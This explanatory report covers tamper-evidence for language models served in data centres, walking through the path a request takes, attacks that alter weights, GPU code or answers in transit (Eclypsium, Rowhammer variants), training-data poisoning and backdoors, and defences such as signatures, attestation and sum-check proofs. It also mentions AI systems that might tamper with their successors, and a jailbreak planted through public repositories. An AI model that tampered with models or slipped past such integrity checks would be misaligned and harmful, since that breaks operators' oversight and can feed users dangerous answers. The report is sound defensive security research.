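# Tamper-evidence for AI models running in data centres

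## How a model's answer is produced in a data centre and where it can be altered

A system is tamper-evident if someone can detect that it has been altered, whether or not anyone could have prevented the alteration. For example, the seal on a medicine bottle doesn't stop anyone from opening it, but the buyer can see if the seal is broken. The same property could be useful for AI models that run in data centres. A person who uses a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, usually sends text to a company's servers and reads the reply. An attacker who has broken into those servers could change the model, its calculations or its answer, and the reader would still see fluent, plausible text. Such an unauthorised change is called an integrity attack, as distinct from stealing the model or shutting down the service. Cryptographers have long had tools for detecting changes to data,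 and researchers are now trying to extend them to the running of a model. Whether a tool detects an attack depends mostly on where the attacker intervenes between the user's question and the answer on the screen.

### The path of a request

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, called weights. Training sets the weights, which determine how the model behaves. Running the trained model on an input to produce an output is called inference. Operators run inference on accelerators, which are chips that carry out many multiplications in parallel. These are usually graphics processing units (GPUs).

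Red Hat (2026) traces one request through llm-d, an open-source system that spreads requests over many model servers. The user's device sends the text to a load balancer at the edge of the data centre, which passes it to a gateway. The gateway matches the web address in the request to a particular model and rewrites that address into the form the model server accepts. It then holds the request and queries a scheduler, which chooses a server. The scheduler compares the servers' queues and checks which servers have recently processed the same opening text, since those can reuse part of the work. The gateway forwards the request to the chosen server, and the answer returns to the user through the gateway.

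Each of these servers has its own copy of the weights, which may be spread over several GPUs if one is too small, according to *Simple is Better* (2026), a paper on request scheduling. An attacker who alters a single copy changes the answers only for users whose requests the scheduler sends to that server, so an operator who tests the service from outside may never reach the altered copy.

For what happens inside the server, a good guide is Gordic, in *Inside vLLM*, a walk through the code of a widely used inference program as it stood in August 2025. When the program starts, it loads the weights into GPU memory and sets aside much of the remaining memory for intermediate results. When a request arrives, the program splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each with its own number. The GPU then runs these numbers through the layers of the model. This is a forward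 pass, and it ends with one score for every token in the model's vocabulary. The scores are called logits. A standard formula turns the logits *z* into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

Here *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, "hospital" with a logit of 2 and "home" with a logit of 1, and *T* is 1. The model then gives "hospital" a probability of 73% and "home" 27%. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling. The sampling seed is the number that determines the random draws. The program appends the token to the text and runs another forward pass to choose the next one. This repeats until the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit, and the program then converts the tokens back into text.

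In the standard design that Gordic describes, the GPU rereads all the weights on every pass. A change to the weights in memory therefore takes effect at the next token, without a restart or a new file.

The server keeps intermediate results for earlier tokens in a key-value cache so that it does not have to recompute them at each step. *Vesta* (2026), a paper on a scheduler for model servers, reports that the cache for a single request of 64,000 tokens takes up 10 gigabytes with one current model. GPU memory cannot hold many caches of this size, so operators move them to the ordinary memory of the same machine or another one. Some services also use one group of machines to process the prompt and a second group to generate the answer, and send the cache between them over the network. The intermediate results for a single answer may therefore pass through several machines before the user sees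 any of it.

### Three places to alter an answer

An attacker can act on the weights, on the running computation, or on the text in transit.

The weights can change either in the stored file, before the server loads it, or in GPU memory afterwards. Either change persists and affects everyone whose requests reach that copy. According to Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*, a model told a user with chest pain to stay at home after the security firm Eclypsium tampered with its weights.

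An attacker can alter the computation without changing the model's weights, for example by inserting a hidden instruction before the user's text, changing the sampling settings, loading a different model for certain customers, or overwriting part of the key-value cache. Some of these changes last for a single request and leave the server exactly as it was, so they are hard to find by inspection afterwards.

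The third target is the text, either the question on its way in or the answer on its way out. The attacker needs access only to a machine on the route that handles readable text, such as the gateway, and not to the model.

Honest services also alter text routinely. Red Hat's gateway rewrites an address, which is harmless. *AEX* (Guan, 2026), a proposal for signing the answers of hosted models, lists more substantial changes, in which intermediate software fills in default settings, adds policy instructions to the prompt, and removes passages from the output. A check that raised an alarm at every difference would produce too many false alarms to be useful. The verifier needs to know whether an authorised party made the change.

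### What tamper-evidence does and does not include

*Integrity* (2025), an entry in the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) glossary, defines data as having integrity if nobody has altered it without authority since it was created, transmitted or stored. Tamper-evidence is a way to check whether this is still true. It is weaker than prevention and therefore often more realistic. An operator may be unable to keep every intruder out of thousands of machines but still able to notice what an intruder did.

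Integrity also differs from confidentiality and availability, the two aims that security engineers usually list with it. Confidentiality concerns who can read the data, and a thief who copies the weights breaches it without changing any answer. Availability concerns whether the service works when someone needs it, and users notice its loss immediately. A breach of integrity has no such symptom, so somebody has to check for it, and the timing of the check matters. Evidence that arrives a week later lets the operator repair the server and warn its customers, but it is of little use to a patient who has already followed altered medical advice.

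### Hashes, commitments, signatures and encrypted connections

A hash function takes data of any length and returns a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, returns 32 bytes. The same data always gives the same value, changing one bit gives a completely different value, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 value. An operator can therefore record the hash of a large weight file, then compute it again later and compare the two values to check whether the file has changed. If an attacker can replace both the file and the recorded hash, the comparison won't reveal the change.

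A hash can reveal changes only to the data it is computed from. vLLM, the program Gordic describes, labels its cached intermediate results with hashes so that it can find them when a later request begins with the same text. It computes each label from a block of 16 tokens and the previous block's label, not from the cached numbers. If someone changed those numbers, the label would still match, and the server would go on using them. This is not a flaw in vLLM, because the labels are only meant for lookup.

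A commitment is a short value, such as a hash, that fixes data so that its owner cannot later swap it unnoticed. An operator who publishes the hash of a model's weights in March cannot claim in June that the model was a different one. A plain hash reveals data that is easy to guess, such as a yes or a no, because anyone can hash both possibilities and compare the results with the published one. Commitment schemes prevent this by mixing in a secret random number.

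AEX shows how far one can get with these simple parts. Chatbots usually send their answers in small pieces, and an attacker might drop, reorder or cut off some of them. Guan chains the pieces together. Let *r* be a commitment to the request as the user sent it, and *e* a commitment to the request as the service actually ran it after any authorised rewriting (if there was none, *e* = *r*). With H for the hash function and *c*ᵢ for the *i*th piece of the answer, and leaving out some fixed labels, the chain is:

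*s*₀ = H(*r*, *e*)

*s*ᵢ = H(*s*ᵢ₋₁, H(*i*, *c*ᵢ))

The last value commits the service to the question and to every piece of the answer, including the number and order of the pieces. An attacker cannot delete the word "not" from the middle of an answer, or pair a genuine answer with a different question, without changing that value.

The attacker could also compute a new chain for the altered text, but digital signatures make this detectable. A signer holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. Only the private key can produce a valid signature, and anyone with the public key can check it. In AEX, the service signs the commitments to the request and the answer together.

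Transport-layer security (TLS), the standard for the encrypted connections that a browser marks with a padlock, also detects changes, but only between the two ends of one connection. In Red Hat's example, separate encrypted connections link the components inside the cluster, and the text is readable at the end of each. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rewriting the Response Path* that TLS authenticates each hop but not the whole route. They study relays, outside companies that forward requests to model providers for a lower price or to get around regional restrictions. Liu and colleagues, whom they cite, tested 428 such services and found nine that injected code into the answers.

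Luo and colleagues propose that the provider sign the parts of an answer that the user's software will execute. In their tests on one widely used relay program, this exposed every altered answer and added 0.0167% to the response time. They were testing their own scheme, but there is little reason to doubt the order of magnitude of the delay, because signing takes little computation. Of the three places where an attacker can act, the text in transit is therefore by far the easiest to protect, provided that the answer is signed close to the model. A signature added by the gateway at the edge of the data centre cannot reveal changes made between the accelerator and the gateway.

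### Compromised and dishonest operators

The attacker considered so far has broken into the servers of an operator that wants to serve the right model. This operator will help detect tampering, and can keep a clean copy of the weights elsewhere, hold its signing keys in separate hardware, and check its own machines without revealing its secrets. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, for example, aims in its Frontier Safety Roadmap for high assurance in the integrity of its own token stream.

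A dishonest operator is a different problem, because it may sell access to an expensive model and run a cheaper one. Guan reports that when Zhang and colleagues audited unofficial services claiming to offer well-known models, 45.83% of the endpoints they evaluated failed a test of the model's identity. Such a service could validly sign every answer, but as Guan acknowledges, a malicious signer's signature proves only that this signer signed.

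Much of the research on checking inference assumes a dishonest operator. An honest operator guarding against an intruder can do the checking itself, as long as the intruder has not reached the machine that does it. If the operator is dishonest, the customer or a third party has to check, using a reference that the operator does not control, and the operator will usually refuse to hand over the weights. In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple mention demand from data centres that want to vouch for the integrity of the work they host, and from customers who want assurance about which model they are getting.

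### A correctly signed wrong answer

In a hypothetical case, a hospital uses a hosted model to help nurses advise callers. The operator is honest and careful. It has published a commitment to the weights, and the hash of the weight file matches that commitment when the server starts. The signing key is stored in a separate device that an attacker cannot reach.

After the weights are loaded into GPU memory, the attacker changes some of them. A nurse then types in the symptoms of a caller with chest pain and asks where the caller should go. The forward pass runs as programmed, but with the changed weights. The logit for "hospital" is still 2, but the logit for "home" is now 4 instead of 1, so the probability of "home" rises from 27% to 88%. The program samples "home", completes the sentence and sends the text to the signing device, which signs it together with the question. The hospital's software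 checks the signature against the operator's public key and accepts it.

No check has failed here. The signature shows that the operator's device signed this answer to this question and that nobody altered the text afterwards, but not how the text was computed. Under the OpenSSF definition, the answer has kept its integrity since the server created it, but the weights have lost theirs. Guan lists proof of the exact model weights among the things that AEX does not attempt.

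Hashing the stored weights again does not obviously help, because the file is unchanged and its hash will match. The operator could hash the contents of GPU memory instead, but software on the compromised server would have to compute the hash, and an attacker who controls that software can make it report the old value.

There are three ways to close the gap. The first is to have the server send a short cryptographic proof that the answer was computed from the given input and the weights the operator committed to. A server using the altered weights could not produce a valid proof. The second is to repeat the computation on a trusted machine with a clean copy of the model, using the same input and sampling seed, and compare the results. For the nurse's question, the clean copy would most likely have said "hospital". The third is to attest the machine. A chip on the server signs a statement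 about the software and configuration the server is running, and the hardware is meant to prevent anyone, including the machine's owner, from interfering after that. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) applies this method to relays by moving the part that handles readable text into a protected region of the processor whose software the client can check. In the hospital's case, attestation would detect a modified inference program. Its protection against changes to the weights after loading depends on whether the hardware actually keeps the attacker out of memory.

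## Experiments that tampered with running models

The hospital example assumes that an attacker can change a model's weights while a server is using them. Security researchers have done this, or something close to it, on machines they controlled. Eclypsium worked through a small device inside the server, while a group at the University of Toronto needed only an ordinary program running on the same GPU. The attacker's initial access determines which defences help and affects how precisely the attacker can change the model, from breaking it at random to changing its answer on a single subject.

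### Attacks through a server's management hardware

A data-centre server usually has smaller computers attached to the main one. A baseboard management controller (BMC) lets administrators manage the server remotely. A data processing unit (DPU) takes over networking, encryption and some security work from the main processor. A DPU can also read and write the server's memory without going through the main processor (direct memory access), and so can an attacker who takes over the DPU.

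Eclypsium used this kind of access when it made a model tell a user with chest pain to stay at home. In another test, its researchers remotely changed a model's weights and greatly raised the probability it gave for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, according to a CNN story that Scripps News carried in October 2026. They worked on an Nvidia computing platform but say the method could apply to other hardware. They also say the attack takes less than a minute and the user notices nothing.

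Random damage to a model would rarely produce a fluent answer with one dangerous recommendation, so Eclypsium could apparently choose what to change. CNN did not name the model or report how far the probability moved. It also did not report whether the model's other answers stayed the same, which matters for detection. Regular testing with a fixed set of questions would reveal a model that had become worse at everything, but could easily miss one that had changed on a single subject.

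For the attack to work, the attacker generally needs to be on a network that reaches a DPU or a BMC, and certain security settings have to be off. Reaching a BMC is sometimes easier than it should be. Eclypsium's blog post *GPUHammer Vulnerability* describes a flaw in widely used BMC software that lets a remote attacker bypass the login. The flaw has the maximum severity score of 10. The security researcher HD Moore disclosed several more BMC flaws in the summer of 2026.

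In an earlier conference talk, *Bootkit-in-front-of-a-bootkit*, Lyakhov and Michael showed how to get past secure boot on Nvidia's BlueField-3 DPU. Secure boot is the check meant to stop a device from starting unapproved software. They then attacked the server's memory from the DPU. The talk isn't an independent replication, because it concerned servers in general rather than AI models and Lyakhov works for Eclypsium, but it does show that one hard part of the attack is possible on a real product.

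Nvidia did not dispute the result. A spokesperson said the company had reviewed "hypothetical scenarios" and found nothing new to the industry, and that strong memory access protections can block the attack. Eclypsium agrees that protections exist but says they work only if operators configure and use them properly. CNN asked two outside experts to review the findings. Joe FitzPatrick, who teaches hardware security, said the attacks are fundamentally the same as other direct memory access attacks and he saw no reason to doubt them. Dominic Rizzo of the Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit, called this a general attack path on modern infrastructure and said the solutions have to start much deeper in the system.

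The two companies therefore disagree more about how much the attack matters than about whether it works. The attack's importance depends on how many AI servers run with the protections off, and neither company gave CNN a figure. Both have a commercial interest in the dispute, since Nvidia sells the hardware and Eclypsium sells software that monitors it.

### Bit flips from an ordinary program

The Toronto group's attacks need much less access. They use an effect called Rowhammer. Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge, in cells arranged in rows. If a program reads one row many times rapidly, charge leaks from the rows nearby, and some of their bits can flip from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. This lets a program change data it has no permission to access. Researchers had studied the effect in the main memory of ordinary computers for about a decade before *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and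 Saileshwar, 2025) showed it on a discrete Nvidia GPU.

Lin and colleagues used an RTX A6000, a workstation GPU that cloud companies also rent out, with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 memory. In their scenario, the attacker and the victim are different customers who take turns on the same GPU, and the attacker has no special privileges. Error correction, an optional feature that repairs flipped bits, is off. They searched four sections of the memory and found eight bits that they could flip.

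They then attacked five well-known image classifiers, models that identify what a picture shows. Flipping a single bit cut the accuracy of one, ResNet50, from 80.26% to 0.02%. The accuracy of the other four fell to about 0.1% or less. The test pictures come from 1,000 categories, so random guessing would score 0.1%.

A single bit can do so much damage because of the way computers store the weights. These classifiers used 16-bit floating-point numbers, in which one bit holds the sign, five bits hold an exponent *E*, and ten bits hold a fraction *M*. The value of an ordinary weight is:

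*w* = ± 2^(*E* − 15) × (1 + *M*/1024)

The highest bit of *E* counts for 16. If it flips from 0 to 1, the weight becomes 2^16, or 65,536, times larger. A weight of 0.02 turns into about 1,311 and overwhelms the other numbers in its layer. A flip in the fraction has a much smaller effect. Lin and colleagues also tested two such flips, which change a weight by about 6% at most, and average accuracy fell from 71.26% to 71.24%.

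The researchers had little control over which weight they hit. They made 50 attempts per model, each on a randomly chosen weight, and reported the worst result. Eight attempts were enough for an average relative loss of more than 99%. When the models used 32-bit numbers, none of the available flips fell on the critical bit, but the researchers expect a longer search would find one that does.

This is very different from the hospital case, because the operator would notice within the first few test pictures that the classifier was wrong 999 times out of 1,000. A more careful attacker would want a change that ordinary tests don't reveal. The experiment still shows that a stranger with a legitimate account can change the weights after the server has loaded and checked them.

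A backdoor makes a model behave normally until its input contains a particular trigger. Li and colleagues claim in the subtitle of their 2025 paper, *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, that one bit flip is enough to backdoor a deep neural network. If this holds for the models that companies deploy, accuracy tests would offer little protection, because the altered model would pass them. The Toronto group did not try to plant backdoors in its GPU experiments.

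### Control of the whole GPU

A GPU's memory holds page tables that record which parts of it each program may use. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) used bit flips to corrupt these tables on an A6000 with error correction off. Their unprivileged program could then read and write all of the GPU's memory, including that of other programs, which gave it more precise control than random flips alone.

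They used this access to copy a language model's weights from a running server. They did not report changing the weights, but the same access would have allowed it. An attacker who has it can set any weight to any value, regardless of which bits happen to be weak. The attack on the nurse's question in the hospital example requires this kind of control.

Lin and colleagues altered a computation by changing the code and leaving the weights alone. They disabled a single branch instruction in the GPU's running copy of cuBLAS, Nvidia's library for multiplying matrices. The accuracy of the same five image classifiers fell from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1%, while their running time changed by less than 7%. The researchers describe this as stealthier than changing the weights, because users cannot inspect the code on the GPU. The change itself is harder to find, but a drop to 0.1% accuracy is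 just as conspicuous as it would be if the weights had been changed.

The experiment matters for tamper-evidence mainly because the weights stayed the same. An operator who hashed the weights in GPU memory would have found nothing wrong, even with a hashing program that the attacker could not touch. A check therefore has to cover the calculation as well as the weights. Rerunning the same pictures on a clean machine would have exposed the change.

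The attack can also spread from the GPU to the rest of the server. The standard protection against direct memory access is the IOMMU, which confines each device to the parts of main memory assigned to it. Lin and colleagues left it on and still gained full administrator control. The GPU has to exchange messages with its driver, the software that operates it from the main processor, and the driver accepted those messages without checking them. This is a reason to be careful with Nvidia's reply that memory protections can block the path, since they may still leave open the memory that a device legitimately uses. It does not show that Eclypsium's attack would work with those protections on, because that attack came from a different device.

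Two other groups also used bit flips on an A6000 to take over the host, the computer that contains the GPU. Hu and colleagues call their attack GDDRHammer, and Wan and colleagues call theirs GeForge. Both presented at the same 2026 conference as GPUBreach, and both needed the IOMMU to be off. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, compared the published flip counts with those of a newer and much stronger attack:

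| Attack | Bit flips per gigabyte on the A6000 | What the researchers achieved | Does error correction stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Ruined five image classifiers | Yes |
| GeForge | 18 | Took over the host with the IOMMU off | Yes |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Altered GPU code; took over the host with the IOMMU on | Yes |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | Took over the host with the IOMMU off | Yes |
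| GPUThor | 114,488 | Crashed the GPU and took over the host | No |

### Error correction as a defence and as an alarm

After GPUHammer, Nvidia advised customers to turn on error correction, which stores an extra byte of check data for every 16 bytes. The GPU can then repair one flipped bit in a block and detect two. Three or more flips can look like a single flip, in which case the attempted repair corrupts the data further without warning. Error correction takes up about 6% of the memory, and Lin and colleagues measured a slowdown of 3% to 10% in machine-learning programs. These overheads are modest, but two cloud companies that the GPUBreach researchers looked at rented out such GPUs with error correction off by default.

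The earlier attacks produced so few bit flips that two almost never fell in the same block. GPUThor produces far more. With error correction off, Lin and colleagues counted between about 73,000 and 378,000 flips per gigabyte on four workstation GPUs, the A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. The best attack on ordinary computer memory has reached 550,000. On the A6000, an unprivileged program needed about one minute to take over the host, down from about 22 hours.

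They then turned error correction on. On the A6000 they caused 94 errors that the GPU detected but could not repair, and one that it did not detect. The undetected error let them take over the host even with the IOMMU on. They could also exploit the detected errors, because the GPU takes about 10 milliseconds to shut down after such an error and the attacker's program can keep using the corrupted data until then. This was long enough for the attack to succeed on a host with the IOMMU off. The preparation took four days and the attack less than two minutes.

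The experiments support the claim that the attack takes over the host with error correction enabled on only one of the four GPUs, the A6000. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reported it for all four. The researchers rented the other three from a cloud company that did not let customers turn error correction on, so they could only count how many bit flips would have exceeded what error correction can handle. Nvidia issued a new security notice on 21 August 2026, and the attack code is due to become public on 15 November.

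Error correction was better at revealing the attack than at stopping it. In this campaign it detected 94 of the 95 errors it could not repair. An operator who treated every such error as a possible attack, and checked the host before returning it to service, would have had plenty of warning. But memory also fails when there is no attack, and an operator who simply reset the GPU after a crash would not find out which had happened.

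Lin and colleagues suggest that administrators watch the GPU's error counts, since a sudden rise in repaired errors can reveal an attack in progress. They also found two weaknesses in this method. The counter of repaired errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and then largely stops, and undetected errors never add to the GPU's record of memory rows it has taken out of use. In the GPUBreach paper, Lin and colleagues recommend a stronger option, in which the hardware stores a message authentication code with sensitive data, and they propose it for the page tables. This code is a short check value that depends on a secret key, so data with flipped bits would no longer match it. Extending it to the weights and code would cover more of the attacks described here.

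### Hardware and models outside the tests

The Toronto group flipped bits only on Nvidia workstation cards from the 2020 Ampere generation, which use GDDR6 memory. Large language models usually run on data-centre GPUs with high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Lin and colleagues tried GPUHammer on one of these, the A100, and on a laptop RTX 3080, and got no flips on either. GPUThor also produced no flips on the A30, which has HBM, or on the A10, L4, L40 and RTX 4090, among others, although the researchers searched only one gigabyte of memory on each. The three Toronto papers include no flip tests on Nvidia's H100 or its successors, on the newer memory types HBM3 and GDDR7, or on accelerators from other manufacturers.

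The failed attempts do not prove that this hardware is safe. Other researchers have flipped bits in HBM2 chips on special test equipment, after around 20,000 activations of a row, compared with at least 12,300 on the A6000. Several newer memory types have error correction inside the chip, which can hide single flips from the attacker without removing the weakness. According to Lin and colleagues, Nvidia's notice says GPUs from the Ampere, Ada, Hopper and Blackwell generations may be affected. It is reasonable to treat bit flips on these GPUs as an open question and, for now, a smaller risk than on an A6000.

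Whether these attacks work also depends on how operators share GPUs. GPUHammer needs the attacker's data to be next to the victim's in the same memory. If an operator reserves whole GPUs for its own model, other customers are excluded and an attacker has to get a program onto the server some other way. Nvidia's confidential computing mode also assigns an entire GPU to one customer. It is a kind of trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated region that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. The GPUHammer researchers say that the mode blocks their attack, while the GPUBreach researchers list its effect on their own attack as unknown.

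The classifiers that the Toronto group damaged are all several years old and tiny by current standards. The group did not alter a language model, though the GPUBreach paper cites earlier work that used bit flips to jailbreak language models, meaning to make them answer requests they would normally refuse. The arithmetic above suggests that one bad flip could also wreck a language model with 16-bit weights. Many operators use quantised models, whose weights are often 8-bit integers. A flip cannot push such an integer outside its range of 256 values, so the damage would usually be smaller. However, quantised models also contain scaling factors, which are often floating-point numbers with the same weakness as 16-bit weights.

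### Answers rewritten in transit

The experiments so far concern weights and code. The best measurement of tampering with the text itself comes from services in actual use. In the survey by Liu and colleagues mentioned earlier, about 2% of the relays injected code into answers.

The true share could be higher, because a general survey would probably miss a relay that rewrites answers only for certain customers or only on certain subjects. But the operators of these relays chose to cheat, so the number of such relays is weak evidence of how often an intruder breaks into an honest operator's data centre and rewrites text there.

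### Poisoned training data and other routes

An attacker can corrupt a model without touching a running server. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report for the think tank IAPS, compare the possible routes and conclude that the main one is training data. They distinguish sabotage, which makes a model less capable, from subversion, which makes it act in the attacker's interest. GPUHammer is an example of sabotage, while Eclypsium's altered answers are closer to subversion. Banerjee and Aarne count political bias, backdoors and "secret loyalties" as subversion. A model with a secret loyalty would pursue the attacker's aims on its own initiative, which they think models cannot yet do.

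They consider foreign states the most likely attackers, because states have the resources and have carried out similar operations against nuclear and industrial systems. Employees and terrorist groups come next. They also list AI systems that might tamper with their successors, though they think current models lack the ability. They consider ordinary criminals unlikely attackers, because criminals can earn more from ransomware or from stealing the weights.

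The argument for prioritising training data is that an outsider can poison it without breaking into anything. Developers collect much of their data from public websites, where an attacker can post text. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment by researchers at Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The number of documents needed hardly grew with model size. Banerjee and Aarne also describe poisoning methods that get past a filter even when its designer knows how the attack works. Poisoning the smaller, mostly private datasets used in the final stages of training requires inside access but gives the attacker more control.

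Banerjee and Aarne rank direct changes to the weights lower because they think such changes are relatively easy to detect. Their examples are setting weights to zero, which is visible on inspection, and adding random noise, which raises the model's measured error compared with saved copies. They are more worried about an attacker replacing the whole model with a poisoned version. They recommend that operators guard against this by signing each saved version and regularly comparing the model in use with a reference hash, ideally through a hardware-enforced channel. They add in a footnote that an attacker could also swap the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model.

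Their argument about detection holds for crude changes to stored weights but is much weaker for a running server. Saved copies and error curves describe the model at the time of training, not the copy in one server's memory today. A change that affects only the advice on chest pain would also barely move the average error over millions of sentences. Comparing weights would not detect the change made in the GPUBreach experiment, which altered only code.

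The ranking may still be right for other reasons. Poisoned training data affects every copy of the model and survives every restart, while a change in one server's memory affects only some users and disappears when the server reloads clean weights. But poisoning is slow and imprecise. An attacker who puts text on public websites cannot know whether the developer will use it or what the model will learn from it. Someone who wants to mislead one organisation during one crisis would have good reason to tamper with a server's memory instead. The defences also differ, because a commitment to the finished weights can be used to detect later changes to them, but not poisoning that happened during training.

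Banerjee and Aarne write that integrity attacks are "already happening in the wild", but their example concerns training data. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories, and the DeepSeek R1 model learned from it how to get around its own safety rules. Banerjee and Aarne cite no confirmed case of an intruder altering a deployed model on its operator's servers, and neither does CNN's story on Eclypsium. The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that this has never happened, because such a change could easily go unnoticed.

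## How a proof of computation works

In the GPUBreach experiment, the researchers altered a calculation but not the weights, so comparing the weights with a clean copy would not have revealed the change. A proof of computation covers both the calculation and the weights. The server, called the prover, sends a short proof with its answer, showing that the answer follows from a stated program, a stated input and the weights the operator committed to. The verifier, which could be the user's software or another of the operator's machines, checks the proof. This can take far less work than repeating the computation, which would require hardware as powerful as the server's.

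### Freivalds' test for matrix products

Most of the computation in a language model is multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. One matrix usually holds weights and the other holds activations, the intermediate results for the tokens in the text. Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices by the standard method takes *n*³ multiplications. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds showed how to check a product with about 3*n*² multiplications.

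Suppose *A* has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). An attacker changes the last entry, so the server returns a matrix *C* with the rows (19, 22) and (43, 51). The verifier picks a vector *x*, multiplies *B* by *x* and *A* by the result, and compares this with *C* times *x*. With *x* = (1, 1):

*Bx* = (11, 15), *A*(*Bx*) = (41, 93), *Cx* = (41, 94)

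The last numbers differ, so *C* is wrong. With *x* = (1, 0):

*Bx* = (5, 7), *A*(*Bx*) = (19, 43), *Cx* = (19, 43)

Now the results agree and the verifier misses the change, because the zero in *x* wipes out the column that contains it.

An attacker who knows the vector *x* in advance can always choose errors that cancel. If the verifier used (1, 1) every time, the attacker could return the rows (19, 22) and (42, 51), which would pass because 42 + 51 is still 93. The verifier therefore has to choose *x* at random after the server has fixed its answer, and draw each entry from many possible values. If 51 is the only wrong entry, the test misses it only when the second entry of *x* is zero. That happens half the time if each entry is either 0 or 1, but one time in a million if the entries come from a million possible values.

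Proof systems take these values from a finite field. The simplest kind contains the whole numbers from 0 to *p* − 1 for some prime *p*, and every result is replaced by its remainder after division by *p*. Thaler's *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* (2023) describes a variant of the test that needs only one random number *r* and uses the vector (1, *r*, *r*², …). A wrong product passes with probability at most (*n* − 1)/*p*. For *n* = 5,120, the width of the open model Qwen2.5-32B, multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes about 134 billion multiplications and checking the result takes about 79 million.

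An honest operator could check much of the computation with this test alone, by having a clean machine with its own copy of the weights apply it to each matrix product. But the server would have to send that machine every intermediate matrix. For 4,096 tokens, a single matrix of activations in a model of this width takes up 63 megabytes at 24 bits per number, and one answer involves hundreds of such matrices. A customer running the test would also need the weights.

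### The sum-check protocol

The sum-check protocol, which dates from the early 1990s, lets a verifier check a very long sum without seeing most of its terms. It relies on the fact that a polynomial of degree *d* in one variable equals zero at no more than *d* points, unless it is zero everywhere. Two different polynomials of degree *d* therefore agree at no more than *d* points, so in a field with billions of elements, they will almost certainly differ at a randomly chosen point.

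Let *f* be a polynomial in *n* variables. The prover claims that *H* is the sum of *f* over all the ways of setting each variable to 0 or 1, which makes 2ⁿ terms. The two sides then proceed as follows:

1. The prover sends a polynomial *g*₁(*X*), which is the same sum with the first variable left open.
2. The verifier checks that *g*₁ has the right degree and that *g*₁(0) + *g*₁(1) = *H*. It then sends a random number *r*₁, called a challenge.
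3. The prover fixes the first variable at *r*₁ and sends *g*₂(*X*), the sum with the second variable left open. The verifier checks that *g*₂(0) + *g*₂(1) = *g*₁(*r*₁) and sends another challenge, *r*₂.
4. They continue until every variable has a random value. The verifier then computes *f*(*r*₁, …, *r*ₙ) itself, once, and compares it with *g*ₙ(*r*ₙ).

A sum of a billion terms takes 30 rounds. The verifier does a few operations in each round and evaluates *f* at a single point at the end.

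MIT's lecture notes *SumCheck* (2026) use the polynomial *f* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ over the field with seven elements. This example shows how a false claim fails. The four terms are 0, 1, 1 and 2, so the true sum is 4. Suppose the prover claims 5. The honest first message would be 2*X* + 1, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 4, so the prover has to send something else, such as 3*X* + 1. This passes the first check, because 1 + 4 = 5. The verifier then picks *r*₁ = 5. The false polynomial gives 16, which is 2 modulo 7, while the true one gives 11, which is 4. The prover now has to defend a second false sum, so it sends 6*X* + 5 instead of the correct *X* + 5. This passes too, because 5 + 11 = 16, or 2 modulo 7. The verifier picks *r*₂ = 3, for which the prover's polynomial gives 2. But *f*(5, 3) is 8, or 1 modulo 7, so the verifier rejects the claim.

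The prover could have escaped detection by luck. In each round its false line met the true line at one of the seven points, and if the verifier had chosen that point, the prover could have answered honestly from then on. In general, a prover that starts with a false sum must send a wrong polynomial in some round, and the wrong polynomial agrees with the right one at no more than *d* points. Adding up this risk over *n* rounds gives a chance of success of at most *nd* divided by the size of the field. In this example the bound is 2/7, and the prover's actual chance was 13/49. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) confirms the protocol's soundness with a computer-checked proof, but this does not rule out errors in programs that use the protocol.

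### Checking a matrix product with sum-check

To apply the protocol to matrices, the prover treats each matrix as a polynomial. For the correct product above, let *c*(*x*, *y*) be the polynomial that has degree one in each variable and equals the entries of the matrix when *x* and *y* are 0 or 1:

*c*(*x*, *y*) = 19(1 − *x*)(1 − *y*) + 22(1 − *x*)*y* + 43*x*(1 − *y*) + 50*xy*

This is the multilinear extension of the matrix, and both sides can evaluate it at other points. At (2, 3) it equals 100, whereas the extension of the matrix with 51 in the corner equals 106. Changing one entry changes the polynomial's value almost everywhere, so the verifier does not need to know which entry to check.

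Let *a* and *b* be the corresponding polynomials for *A* and *B*. The rule for multiplying matrices then becomes a sum over the index *k* that the two matrices share:

*c*(*x*, *y*) = Σₖ *a*(*x*, *k*) · *b*(*k*, *y*)

At the point (2, 3), *a* takes the values 5 and 6 for the two values of *k*, and *b* takes the values 8 and 10. The sum is 5 × 8 + 6 × 10 = 100, as it should be. There is only one variable to sum over, so the protocol takes one round. The prover sends the product of the two polynomials with *k* left open:

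*g*(*X*) = (5 + *X*)(8 + 2*X*) = 40 + 18*X* + 2*X*²

The verifier checks that *g*(0) + *g*(1) = 40 + 60 = 100 and picks a challenge, say 4. It computes *g*(4) = 144 and then only has to confirm that *a*(2, 4) = 9 and *b*(4, 3) = 16, since 9 × 16 = 144. The protocol has reduced a claim about the whole product to a claim about one value of each input matrix. If the first matrix had 8,192 columns and the second had 8,192 rows, instead of two each, this would take 13 rounds.

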